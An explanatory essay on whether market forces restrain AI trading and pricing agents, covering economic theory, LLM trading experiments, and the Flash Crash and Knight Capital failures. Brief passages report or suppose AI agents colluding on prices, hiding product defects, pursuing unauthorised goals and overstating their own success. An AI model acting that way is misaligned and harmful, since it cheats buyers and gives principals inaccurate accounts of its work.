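# Do prices, budgets and losses restrain AI agents that act in markets?

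## How prices, budgets and losses could restrain an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a set goal through a series of its own actions, such as setting prices, placing orders or sending messages. Some AI agents are small pricing programs that learn from their own sales. Others are language model agents, which are built on large language models and take instructions in ordinary language. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. An agent that buys and sells faces the same pressures as a human trader. Goods cost money, money runs out, rivals cut their prices, and businesses that keep losing money close. Market discipline is the restraint that prices, competition, losses and the threat of failure place on behaviour without anyone giving an order. How well it works on AI agents is an open question. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents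 to make searching and bargaining much cheaper, but see no guarantee that markets will become more efficient, particularly where agents impose costs on one another, serve their principals imperfectly or know more than the other side.

A program with $100 in its account and no way to borrow can waste at most $100, however foolish its instructions. But when two rival shops each use a program that sets prices to earn as much as possible, both earn more if both keep prices high, and the pursuit of profit then causes the behaviour that competition should prevent. Experiments have shown both patterns. In a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, described in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013), programs that bid at random within a budget traded near the textbook price. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and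 colleagues, 2020) found that pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive level without communicating with one another.

### Five routes of restraint

Market discipline covers at least five mechanisms, and each needs something different in order to work.

The most familiar restraint is the price itself. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it without needing to know the cause, and some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too. A price signal is a price that people take as information about how scarce or wanted something is. The price also confronts the buyer with an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, because a dollar spent on tin cannot buy anything else. Hayek was writing about coordination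 more than restraint, but he described the task as getting people to do desirable things "without anyone having to tell them what to do".

Prices can restrain an AI agent only if they move, and Hayek conceded that the mechanism works less well as prices grow more rigid. The agent's goal must also give some weight to money. A purchasing agent told to secure tin by Friday at any price will pay more when the price rises. The price must also include the cost that matters. If smoke from a smelter harms people who neither buy nor sell tin, the price of tin leaves out their loss, which economists call an externality. An agent could respond perfectly to that price and still cause the harm.

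A budget constraint, the limit that available money puts on what an agent can buy or bid, requires much less of the agent. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that it makes buyers respond to prices even if they choose without any reason at all. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the argument with onions in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). When onions become more expensive, a fixed grocery budget buys fewer of them, so even a shopper who fills the basket at random will on average take home fewer. Peck (2006) gives average purchases as αI/p, where I is the budget, p the price and α the average share of the budget spent on the good. Becker's random shopper has an α of one half, so with $100 to spend, that shopper buys on average 50 onions at $1 each or 25 at $2. Becker's other extreme case was the inert buyer, who keeps buying the same basket until it is no longer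 affordable.

This is a strong result about quantities, but it gives less assurance of good behaviour, because a budget limits how much an agent spends but not what it buys. Sundstrom (2014) quotes Becker's line that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but warns against reading too much into it. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer accept that random buyers produce an orderly market, but argue that this leaves no grounds for calling the outcome optimal, because random purchases do not reflect what the buyers want.

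*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had assumed buyers who take prices as given. Many AI agents are sellers, and a budget does little to stop a seller from raising a price, because doing so requires no money in hand. Even a buyer's budget limits it only if someone enforces it. Shalizi treats budgets as facts about institutions, not individuals, and the same applies to software. A prepaid card gives an agent a firm limit, but the limit is softer if the agent can sign contracts that fall due next year.

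A budget also constrains an agent only when the money runs out. Losses could change its behaviour well before then through profit and loss feedback, which means the gains and losses that follow from an agent's actions, when they reach the agent or those who can change or stop it. This feedback is not automatic, because a bad sale does not by itself alter a language model agent's underlying model. The loss changes later behaviour only if a record of it enters the text the model reads, a developer retrains the model, or a person notices and rewrites the instructions.

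Even a learner that receives every loss may not improve. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, named two conditions that trial and error must meet to arrive at the best course of action. The learner must be able to classify a trial as a success or a failure by comparing its result with what other actions would have brought. Results must also improve at every step toward the best one. Alchian's illustration is a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to climb down first. In a changing market, the comparison with other actions becomes unreliable. A seller who raised the price in the week the weather turned cannot easily tell which change affected sales. Alchian thought the available evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable" to the idea that economic life meets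 these conditions.

Armen Alchian's theory doesn't require anyone to learn. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Firms that make losses disappear in the same way, whatever their owners were thinking. This process needs variety among firms, but a thousand copies of one language model with similar instructions could all take the same wrong road. It also removes the failed firm without necessarily removing the software that ruined it, which may already be running in another firm.

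Two further points in Alchian's paper weaken this safeguard. Survival depends on being better than actual competitors, and he compares it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Survival is also partly luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long profitable run by one trading program out of many thousands is therefore weak evidence that its method is sound.

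That leaves undercutting by rivals. If one seller charges too much, another can take its customers by charging slightly less. This works only if a rival can serve those customers and gains by doing so, and the gain is less certain than it looks.

### Two sellers and ten buyers

Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 a unit. In every round, ten buyers want one unit each and will pay up to $2. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices match.

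If both sellers charge $1, neither earns anything, but a higher price would lose every customer and a lower one would lose money on each sale. So $1 is the competitive price, the price at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Game theorists call this a one-round Nash equilibrium. (If prices move in whole cents, undercutting can also stop a cent or two above $1, but this doesn't affect what follows.) The monopoly price, which gives the sellers the highest combined profit, is $2. At that price they earn $10 a round between them, and above it nobody buys. Any price held above the competitive price is supracompetitive, which here means above $1 and up to $2.

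Suppose both sellers charge $2. Each sells five units and makes a $5 profit. If one cuts its price to $1.99, it wins all ten buyers and makes $9.90. In a single round, each seller gains by undercutting the other, so the high price should fall.

Repetition changes this if the rival responds to any cut by charging $1 forever. The seller who undercut then earns $9.90 once and nothing later, while a seller who leaves the price alone earns $5 in every round. Which is worth more depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. The steady stream is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ), which is at least $9.90 when δ is about 0.495 or more. High prices therefore hold if the sellers value the next round's profit at roughly half of today's or more. The threat is credible because once one seller has gone back to $1, the other can do no better than to charge $1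 too.

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high by reacting to each other, without talking or making an agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), points out that this need not involve collusion in the legal sense. The report derives the same threshold in general form (exactly one half, for the smallest possible undercut) and then works out how it changes with market structure. The higher the threshold, the harder it is to keep prices high.

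| Market | Lowest δ at which high prices hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n sellers | 1 − 1/n | 0.50 for two, 0.67 for three, 0.90 for ten |
| Two sellers; a competitor enters for one round with probability μ | 1/(2 − μ) | 0.67 if μ is one half |
| Two sellers who cannot see each other's prices; demand vanishes in a round with probability μ | 1/(2(1 − μ)) | 0.63 if μ is one fifth |
| Two sellers who fix their prices for T rounds at a time | (1/2)^(1/T) | 0.94 if T is twelve |

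Hidden prices make collusion harder because a seller with no customers cannot tell whether a rival cut its price or demand was low. The seller has to start a price war in either case, since otherwise cheating would go unpunished, so some price wars start when no one has cheated. Collusion is also harder when sellers cannot change their prices quickly, because one who undercuts keeps the extra customers for longer before the rival can respond. Pricing software tends to remove both obstacles, since it can read rivals' posted prices and change its own many times a day.

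Patience also hardly matters when rounds are short. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if δ reflects only the interest rate, two sellers can sustain the high price as long as the rate between one round and the next is below 100%. When a round lasts an hour, that condition holds in any ordinary economy. The theory does not predict that such sellers will collude. With a high enough δ, any price from $1 to $2 can persist, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economics has little to offer on which of these a given industry will settle on. Some experimental evidence supports the direction of the effect. Bruttel found collusion less likely in markets where the required discount factor was higher.

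To compare outcomes across markets, economists use a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0 under full competition and 1 at the monopoly outcome. In the example, competitive profit is $0 and monopoly profit is $10, so two sellers who both charge $1.60 earn $6 together and score 0.6.

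### Profit as a goal and profit as a limit

Profit was the two sellers' only goal. Market discipline steers an agent with that goal towards whatever is profitable, which may be cutting costs or improving the product, but may equally be charging $2. Stronger profit incentives do not help if the profitable action is harmful.

Other agents have a different goal, and profit only limits how far they can pursue it. That limit can be loose, because the firms that survive in Alchian's account are those with positive profits, which he distinguished from maximum profits. Suppose the agent running one of the two shops wants to sell to as many people as possible, or to score well on some internal measure. At the competitive price of $1, any extra spending on that goal produces a loss. At $2, it has $5 a round to spend as it likes and can stay in business indefinitely. High prices harm buyers and also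 weaken the market's restraint on the seller. Many agents will fall between these types. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models one that weighs its firm's profit against an unauthorised task.

### Exploiting the market and escaping its feedback

An agent can exploit the market, meaning its harmful behaviour is itself profitable. Holding the price at $2 is an example of market power, the ability to profit by keeping a price above the competitive level. Deception is another form. Suppose the product breaks after a week and buyers who knew this would pay only 80 cents. An honest seller could not cover its cost of $1. A seller who hides the defect still charges $2 and earns $1 on each unit, and its accounts look good until buyers find out and go elsewhere. That correction is plausible for groceries, which people buy repeatedly, but much less so for something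 they buy once.

Competition can also make externalities worse. Suppose that each unit does 30 cents of damage to the neighbours, and that a seller could prevent it for 20 cents. Prevention would save society 10 cents a unit. But a seller who pays for it has a unit cost of $1.20 and loses all ten buyers to a rival who skips it and charges $1.10. In this case, the undercutting that protects buyers from a price of $2 also drives out the careful seller.

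An agent can also escape the market's feedback when its behaviour loses money but the losses fall on somebody else or come too late to matter. Suppose a principal tells an agent to maximise the number of units sold, and the agent charges 90 cents. It wins all ten buyers and loses $1 a round, yet it has fully achieved the goal it was given. The principal bears the loss, or a lender does if the principal borrowed the money. The selling stops when one of them steps in or the account is empty.

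An account with $1,000 in it lasts a thousand rounds. If a round takes a day, that is more than two and a half years, and an owner who checks the books once a month will have about thirty chances to notice the losses. If a round takes a second, the account is empty in under seventeen minutes.

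## Random bidders and language models in laboratory markets

An empty account stops an agent only after its money is gone. A rule that blocked every losing trade would restrain it earlier, and economists have tested such a rule on programs with no intelligence.

Their setting was the double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at the same time. Any buyer can top the best bid so far, and any seller can undercut the lowest ask. When a bid and an ask meet or cross, the two sides trade at whichever was called first. Most major financial exchanges use a version of this mechanism (Cliff 2021, *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*). In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that even a small group of people trading this way, without knowing one another's costs or values, soon settles near the equilibrium price, at which the quantity buyers want equals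 the quantity sellers offer.

### Programs that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs. Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit and each seller had a private cost, so a buyer with a value of $100 who paid $80 gained $20. One set of programs picked prices at random between 1 and 200. A second set did the same, except that buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that this second strategy took one line of code. It had no memory, did not learn and was not designed to maximise anything.

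Economists score such markets by allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible gain from trade that the traders achieve. According to Ladley's (2012) review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, business students and the no-loss programs both came close to 99%, while the unrestricted programs reached no more than about 90%. Gode and Sunder suspected a software error and spent months looking for one, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

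A market with two buyers and two sellers shows why one restriction has such a large effect. The buyers value the good at $10 and $4, and the sellers have costs of $2 and $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, for a gain of $8. Suppose a buyer and a seller meet at random and each names a random price of up to $10. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

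| Pair | Gain if they trade | Chance of a trade, no rule | Chance of a trade, no-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 buyer, $2 seller | $8 | 50% | 40% |
| $10 buyer, $8 seller | $2 | 50% | 10% |
| $4 buyer, $2 seller | $2 | 50% | 6% |
| $4 buyer, $8 seller | −$4 | 50% | 0% |

Without the rule, every pair is equally likely to trade, and if the meetings go on long enough, both sellers will sell. The total gain is then $4, half the maximum, whoever trades with whom. With the rule, the $4 buyer and the $8 seller can never trade with each other. The best pair has about a 71% chance of trading first, and the average total gain rises to about $6.84, or 86% of the maximum. No one in this market is trying to earn anything, but a buyer with a high value has more room to bid high, so the trades with the largest gains tend to happen first.

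Efficiency also depends on the rules of the auction. Sunder reports that when traders can keep bidding, random bidders capture at least 81% of the possible gains on average, even with the least favourable values and costs. If the auction closes after one round, that minimum drops to 50%. Much of the efficiency comes from two ordinary rules, that traders must honour their bids and that the highest bid goes first. Efficiency also falls when traders operate in several linked markets and hold stock between them.

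### Two objections to the random bidders

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, objected that random traders find the competitive price only when supply and demand have convenient shapes. Suppose that every buyer values the good at $5, that sellers' costs rise steadily from $1 to well above $5, and that there are plenty of buyers. Competition among the buyers should push the price up to $5. But random buyers bid anywhere between zero and $5, so the average price must be below $5. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) gives an example from a closely related model, in which the average price is 0.438 and the competitive price is 0.52. It also reports that later work found fault with Cliff and Bruten's mathematics, but the gap between the two prices remains.

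Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, explained why prices had seemed to converge among random bidders. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and then leave. In their example, the first trade can happen at any price from 30 to 140. If the traders leave in that order, the last trade can happen only at a price from 55 to 65, and the equilibrium lies between 55 and 60. The researchers then removed this effect by having the computer pass each used value or cost to another trader, so that supply and demand never shrank. Human traders still converged on the equilibrium price, but the random programs did not. A shop or an exchange that gains new customers all day is closer to this design.

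The finding about efficiency has held up better. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) notes that Cliff and Bruten agreed that the market mechanism plays a major role in efficiency. Random bidders who avoid losses get most goods to the people who value them most, though prices can be far from equilibrium.

The other objection is to the word "budget", which Gode and Sunder used for their no-loss rule. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that a buyer with $500 in the bank can bid $500 for something worth $100 to her. A market organiser may reasonably stop her from bidding money she lacks, but it has no reason to cap her bids at $100, and it cannot do so because it does not know what the good is worth to her. In their view, the rule describes how a sensible trader behaves, and the market does not impose it.

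Sunder still regards the no-loss rule as almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets place on traders, but he also writes that the freedom to refuse an offer will not help buyers who do not know what a good is worth to them. For AI agents, Gjerstad and Shachat's argument is more convincing. A principal can easily set a budget by loading $500 onto a card, but to give an agent a no-loss rule, the principal must know what each purchase is worth and program that value into the agent.

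A plain cash limit does much less. Ladley describes a 2006 model by Duffy and Ünver in which nearly random traders may bid whatever they like as long as their balance stays above zero. The model reproduces the price bubbles that human traders create in experiments, in which prices climb far above what an asset will pay out and then collapse. (Its traders also start from the previous period's prices and are likelier to buy early on, so the looser limit is not the only cause.)

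### Language models and price bubbles

A no-loss rule is hard to write for shares, because whether a purchase makes a loss depends on what other people will pay later. But experimenters can create an asset whose fundamental value, the worth of its future payments, is easy to calculate. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a share that pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, in each of 30 periods. The experimenters buy it back for 14 at the end. Cash earns 5% interest per period. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so the share's fundamental value is 14 throughout.

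Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash and was instructed to maximise its own profit. In the first markets, all 20 traders were copies of one language model. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people. In the table, the typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between the market price and 14.

| Traders | Typical gap from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
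| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below value, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble, then a crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise with no crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

The budget contributed little to the models' good results. The market started with 25 units of cash per share, and interest and dividends raised that to about 155 by the end, enough to pay eleven times what a share was worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept prices near a share's value of 14, although they had enough cash to bid far higher.

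Profit did not clearly separate good judgement from bad either. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of the six models into the same market. The price stayed near 14 in two of the three runs, and the third produced a bubble. The models' average final wealth ranged only from 669 to 690, and a trader who never bought or sold could expect to finish with about 674. GPT-3.5, which had priced the share worst when trading with its own copies, finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but a principal who looked only at final wealth would have had little reason to replace any of them.

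Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a design where agents forecast prices and do not trade. Six agents forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds, and a formula turns their average forecast into the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The scoring rewards agents for predicting one another, even when the price is far from that value. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, but if all six keep forecasting 100, it is about 98. Each forecast of 100 would then earn about 1,200 of a possible 1,300 points a round for accuracy. An agent that kept forecasting 60 while the price stayed near 98 would earn nothing, because an error of more than 7 scores zero.

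GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept prices at or very near 60. Five other models produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. The remaining seven models avoided bubbles but had smaller pricing errors or swings. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced a bubble.

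Pricing did not improve steadily as models became more capable. Saxena and colleagues found that a model needs some skill at extending a trend before it can produce a bubble, and that the most capable models in their test were skilled enough to work out the asset's value. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on but not with it off. Gemini 3 Flash's good result is weaker than it looks, because the model sometimes referred to the price formula, which its instructions did not contain, so it may have recognised a published experiment.

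Mixing the models made the outcome much harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues ran the same market 50 times with six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. About half the runs ended in a bubble, sometimes after a long calm period.

The researchers also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, scored badly and switched to following the trend. Gemini earned an average of 536 points a round, more than the Qwen agents around it, and GPT-5 Mini earned 320. Adding Gemini made the bubbles rise and burst faster, while adding GPT-5 Mini slowed their rise. Profit and loss feedback drew these agents away from the asset's true value.

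No one lost real money in either study. Language models have traded with real money in contests such as Alpha Arena, in late 2025, but a short contest reveals very little about skill. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 20 percentage points a year, which would be exceptional, and that its yearly lead has a standard deviation of 40 points. Over one month, its expected lead is less than 2 points and the standard deviation is about 12, so it would still fall behind the market in roughly 44% of months. Its expected total lead would take 16 years to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

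### Bidding without knowing one's own costs

Gode and Sunder's programs had an advantage because the experimenters gave each one the exact cost or value of every unit. An agent that does not know its own costs cannot respond well to a price, because it cannot tell which prices would lose it money.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, measured how well language models predict their own chances of success and costs. (A separate benchmark with almost the same name, *Market-Bench* by Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), has models bid for stock within a budget and then sell it to shoppers.) *MarketBench* gave six models 93 real software problems and, before each attempt, asked the model how likely it was to solve the problem in one try and how many tokens it would use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Developers charge by the token, so the token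 estimate is also an estimate of cost.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
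| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. Only the two Claude models forecast their success on individual tasks more accurately than if they had given their overall success rate as the forecast every time.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned these answers into bids in a simulated auction. The buyer pays only for a solved task, and a failure costs the agent a $2 penalty. If p is the agent's stated chance of success and c its expected token cost, it breaks even with a bid of

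b = (c + 2(1 − p)) / p

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, 80.6%. Leaving token costs aside, that success rate justifies a bid of about 48 cents. Gemini's average confidence implies a bid of 15 cents, and GPT-5.2's implies $1.16. The simulation drew the buyer's maximum price at random between zero and $1, and the model won the task if its bid was lower. Gemini won 85% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 won 5%, because GPT-5.2 bid too high for work it could do. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of 0.6 cents a task. It would have made 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve.

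Overconfidence hurt performance in a working system, where the six models bid for 50 of the tasks and the operator paid the computing costs of every attempt. The models solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in a second. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which won more of the work by bidding aggressively and then performed poorly. When GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks to the same six models instead, they solved 27. The two bidding runs differed too much for the test to show whether bidding or central assignment works better.

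Before each forecast, the researchers showed the model a record of its past results: its success rate on the other tasks, its usual confidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from about 11 percentage points to 6, but average profit in the simulated auction barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents a task. The record could correct a model's general confidence, but the models remained poor at predicting which tasks they would fail.

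## The 2010 Flash Crash and the Knight Capital loss

Programs were trading with real money at high speed long before language model agents existed. Two of their failures are unusually well documented because US regulators studied the trading records. On 6 May 2010, a program kept selling into a collapsing market because its instructions did not take price into account. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trades.

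### Thirteen minutes of selling

Investors were already nervous on 6 May about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming report on US jobs. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, later testified that the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 1.5% by 2 p.m. Eastern time.

At 2:32 p.m., the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Selling E-minis earns money when the index falls, so the sale protected the company against a drop in the value of the shares it already owned.

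The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the next half hour in a joint report, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length. The program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Fast automated traders and arbitrageurs bought many of the first E-mini contracts. The arbitrageurs also sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

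At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level, would push the price past a set limit. For the E-mini the limit was six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but not trade. The market then reopened with an auction, as it opens each day. Prices steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the crash.

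Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Accenture, for example, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). It could trade at one cent because some dealers kept placeholder bids at that price, and once the real bids had gone, an order to sell at any price went to a placeholder.

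Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices, many of them for retail customers. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. A sale at half the 2:40 price did not meet the 60% cut-off, so it stood and the seller bore the loss.

### A rule that speeds itself up

Tying sales to volume can be less cautious than it seems, because buyers in a busy market do not necessarily want to keep what they buy. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kyle, describes a "hot potato" effect in which fast traders passed contracts among themselves. Volume jumped, and the 9% rule then made the program sell faster.

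A small example shows the loop. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens. Each contract that the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + k × (0.09 × volume in the previous minute)

The table shows how many contracts the program sells in each minute, starting from a previous volume of 10,000.

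| Minute | Buyers keep the contracts (k = 1) | Contracts change hands 6 times (k = 6) | Contracts change hands 12 times (k = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If buyers keep the contracts, sales level off at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, they level off at about 1,960. If k, the number of times each contract changes hands, is above 1/0.09, or about 11, the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. The price does not appear in the formula, so a 5% fall does not change the next sale. An instruction to stop selling below a certain price would have broken the loop.

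These values of k are illustrative. The real program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute over the thirteen minutes, which Kyle points out was fast compared with other sales of similar size.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, defended the seller. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low point. The program did more than half of its selling while prices were rising, and no one else in the market knew the full size of the order.

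Those percentages are less reassuring than they look, because total volume includes the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. In the last column of the example, the program accounts for only 7% of the volume in the fifth minute, although it is the only trader that sells more than it buys. The one-minute delay also lowers the program's share when volume is rising. If volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume accounts for only 5% of the current minute's volume.

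It is more useful to compare the order with the amount that professional intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days studied. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The regulators used an early version of this research, so it does not independently confirm their report. But Aldrich and colleagues, who analysed the exchange's order records at millisecond detail, also concluded that a large sale in an already unsettled market was enough to explain the crash.

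Kyle concluded that the fast traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such traders among more than 15,000 accounts. These 16 made up about a third of trading volume over the three days before the crash. Their buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as before it. They bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as prices fell further.

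The behaviour of the high-frequency traders is still a problem for the idea that market discipline restrains trading programs. Unlike the selling program, these traders responded to prices within seconds, and they limited their risk by keeping their holdings small. This protected each of them, but it also led them to sell when buyers were most needed.

In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen emphasise the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep an asset's price aligned across exchanges, and the paper offers what it calls suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers explained that the first stocks whose prices diverged across venues were also the first to crash. They also found that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller that relies on one venue. Waddell & Reed therefore had a financial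 reason to sell more slowly, but its program had no rule that would have slowed the sale.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, a London trader called Navinder Singh Sarao. He used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give other traders a false picture of supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best asking price and moved them whenever the market moved. On 6 May it modified its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book until they were cancelled at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

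Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He spent four months in jail after his arrest. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing what the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) called "extraordinary cooperation".

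Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They found almost no relationship between imbalances that far from the market price and later price movements, though they could not rule out that some programs were monitoring such imbalances. The plea established that Sarao broke the law, but not how far prices would have fallen without him. The case is clearer evidence that deception can be profitable in a market. Sarao's scheme made money for years, until police arrested him in April 2015, and the court ordered him to hand over $12.9 million in gains on top of a penalty.

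Even the effect of the five-second halt is disputed. CME Group credited it with bringing buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed as prices fell. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be marked as late. Traders may have pulled out because they could not trust the data, and returned once they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and accepted that the halt may have been necessary but not sufficient.

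The best-supported explanation for the Flash Crash is a large sale, made without regard to price, in a market that was already short of buyers. Fast traders and broken links between exchanges probably made the fall steeper, but no one has established how much each contributed.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure has a much clearer cause. In 2012 the firm handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still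 worked properly.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code reused the software switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server and started the old function, Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' requests were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but this information never reached the router. Power Peg produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares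 it had sold but did not own.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

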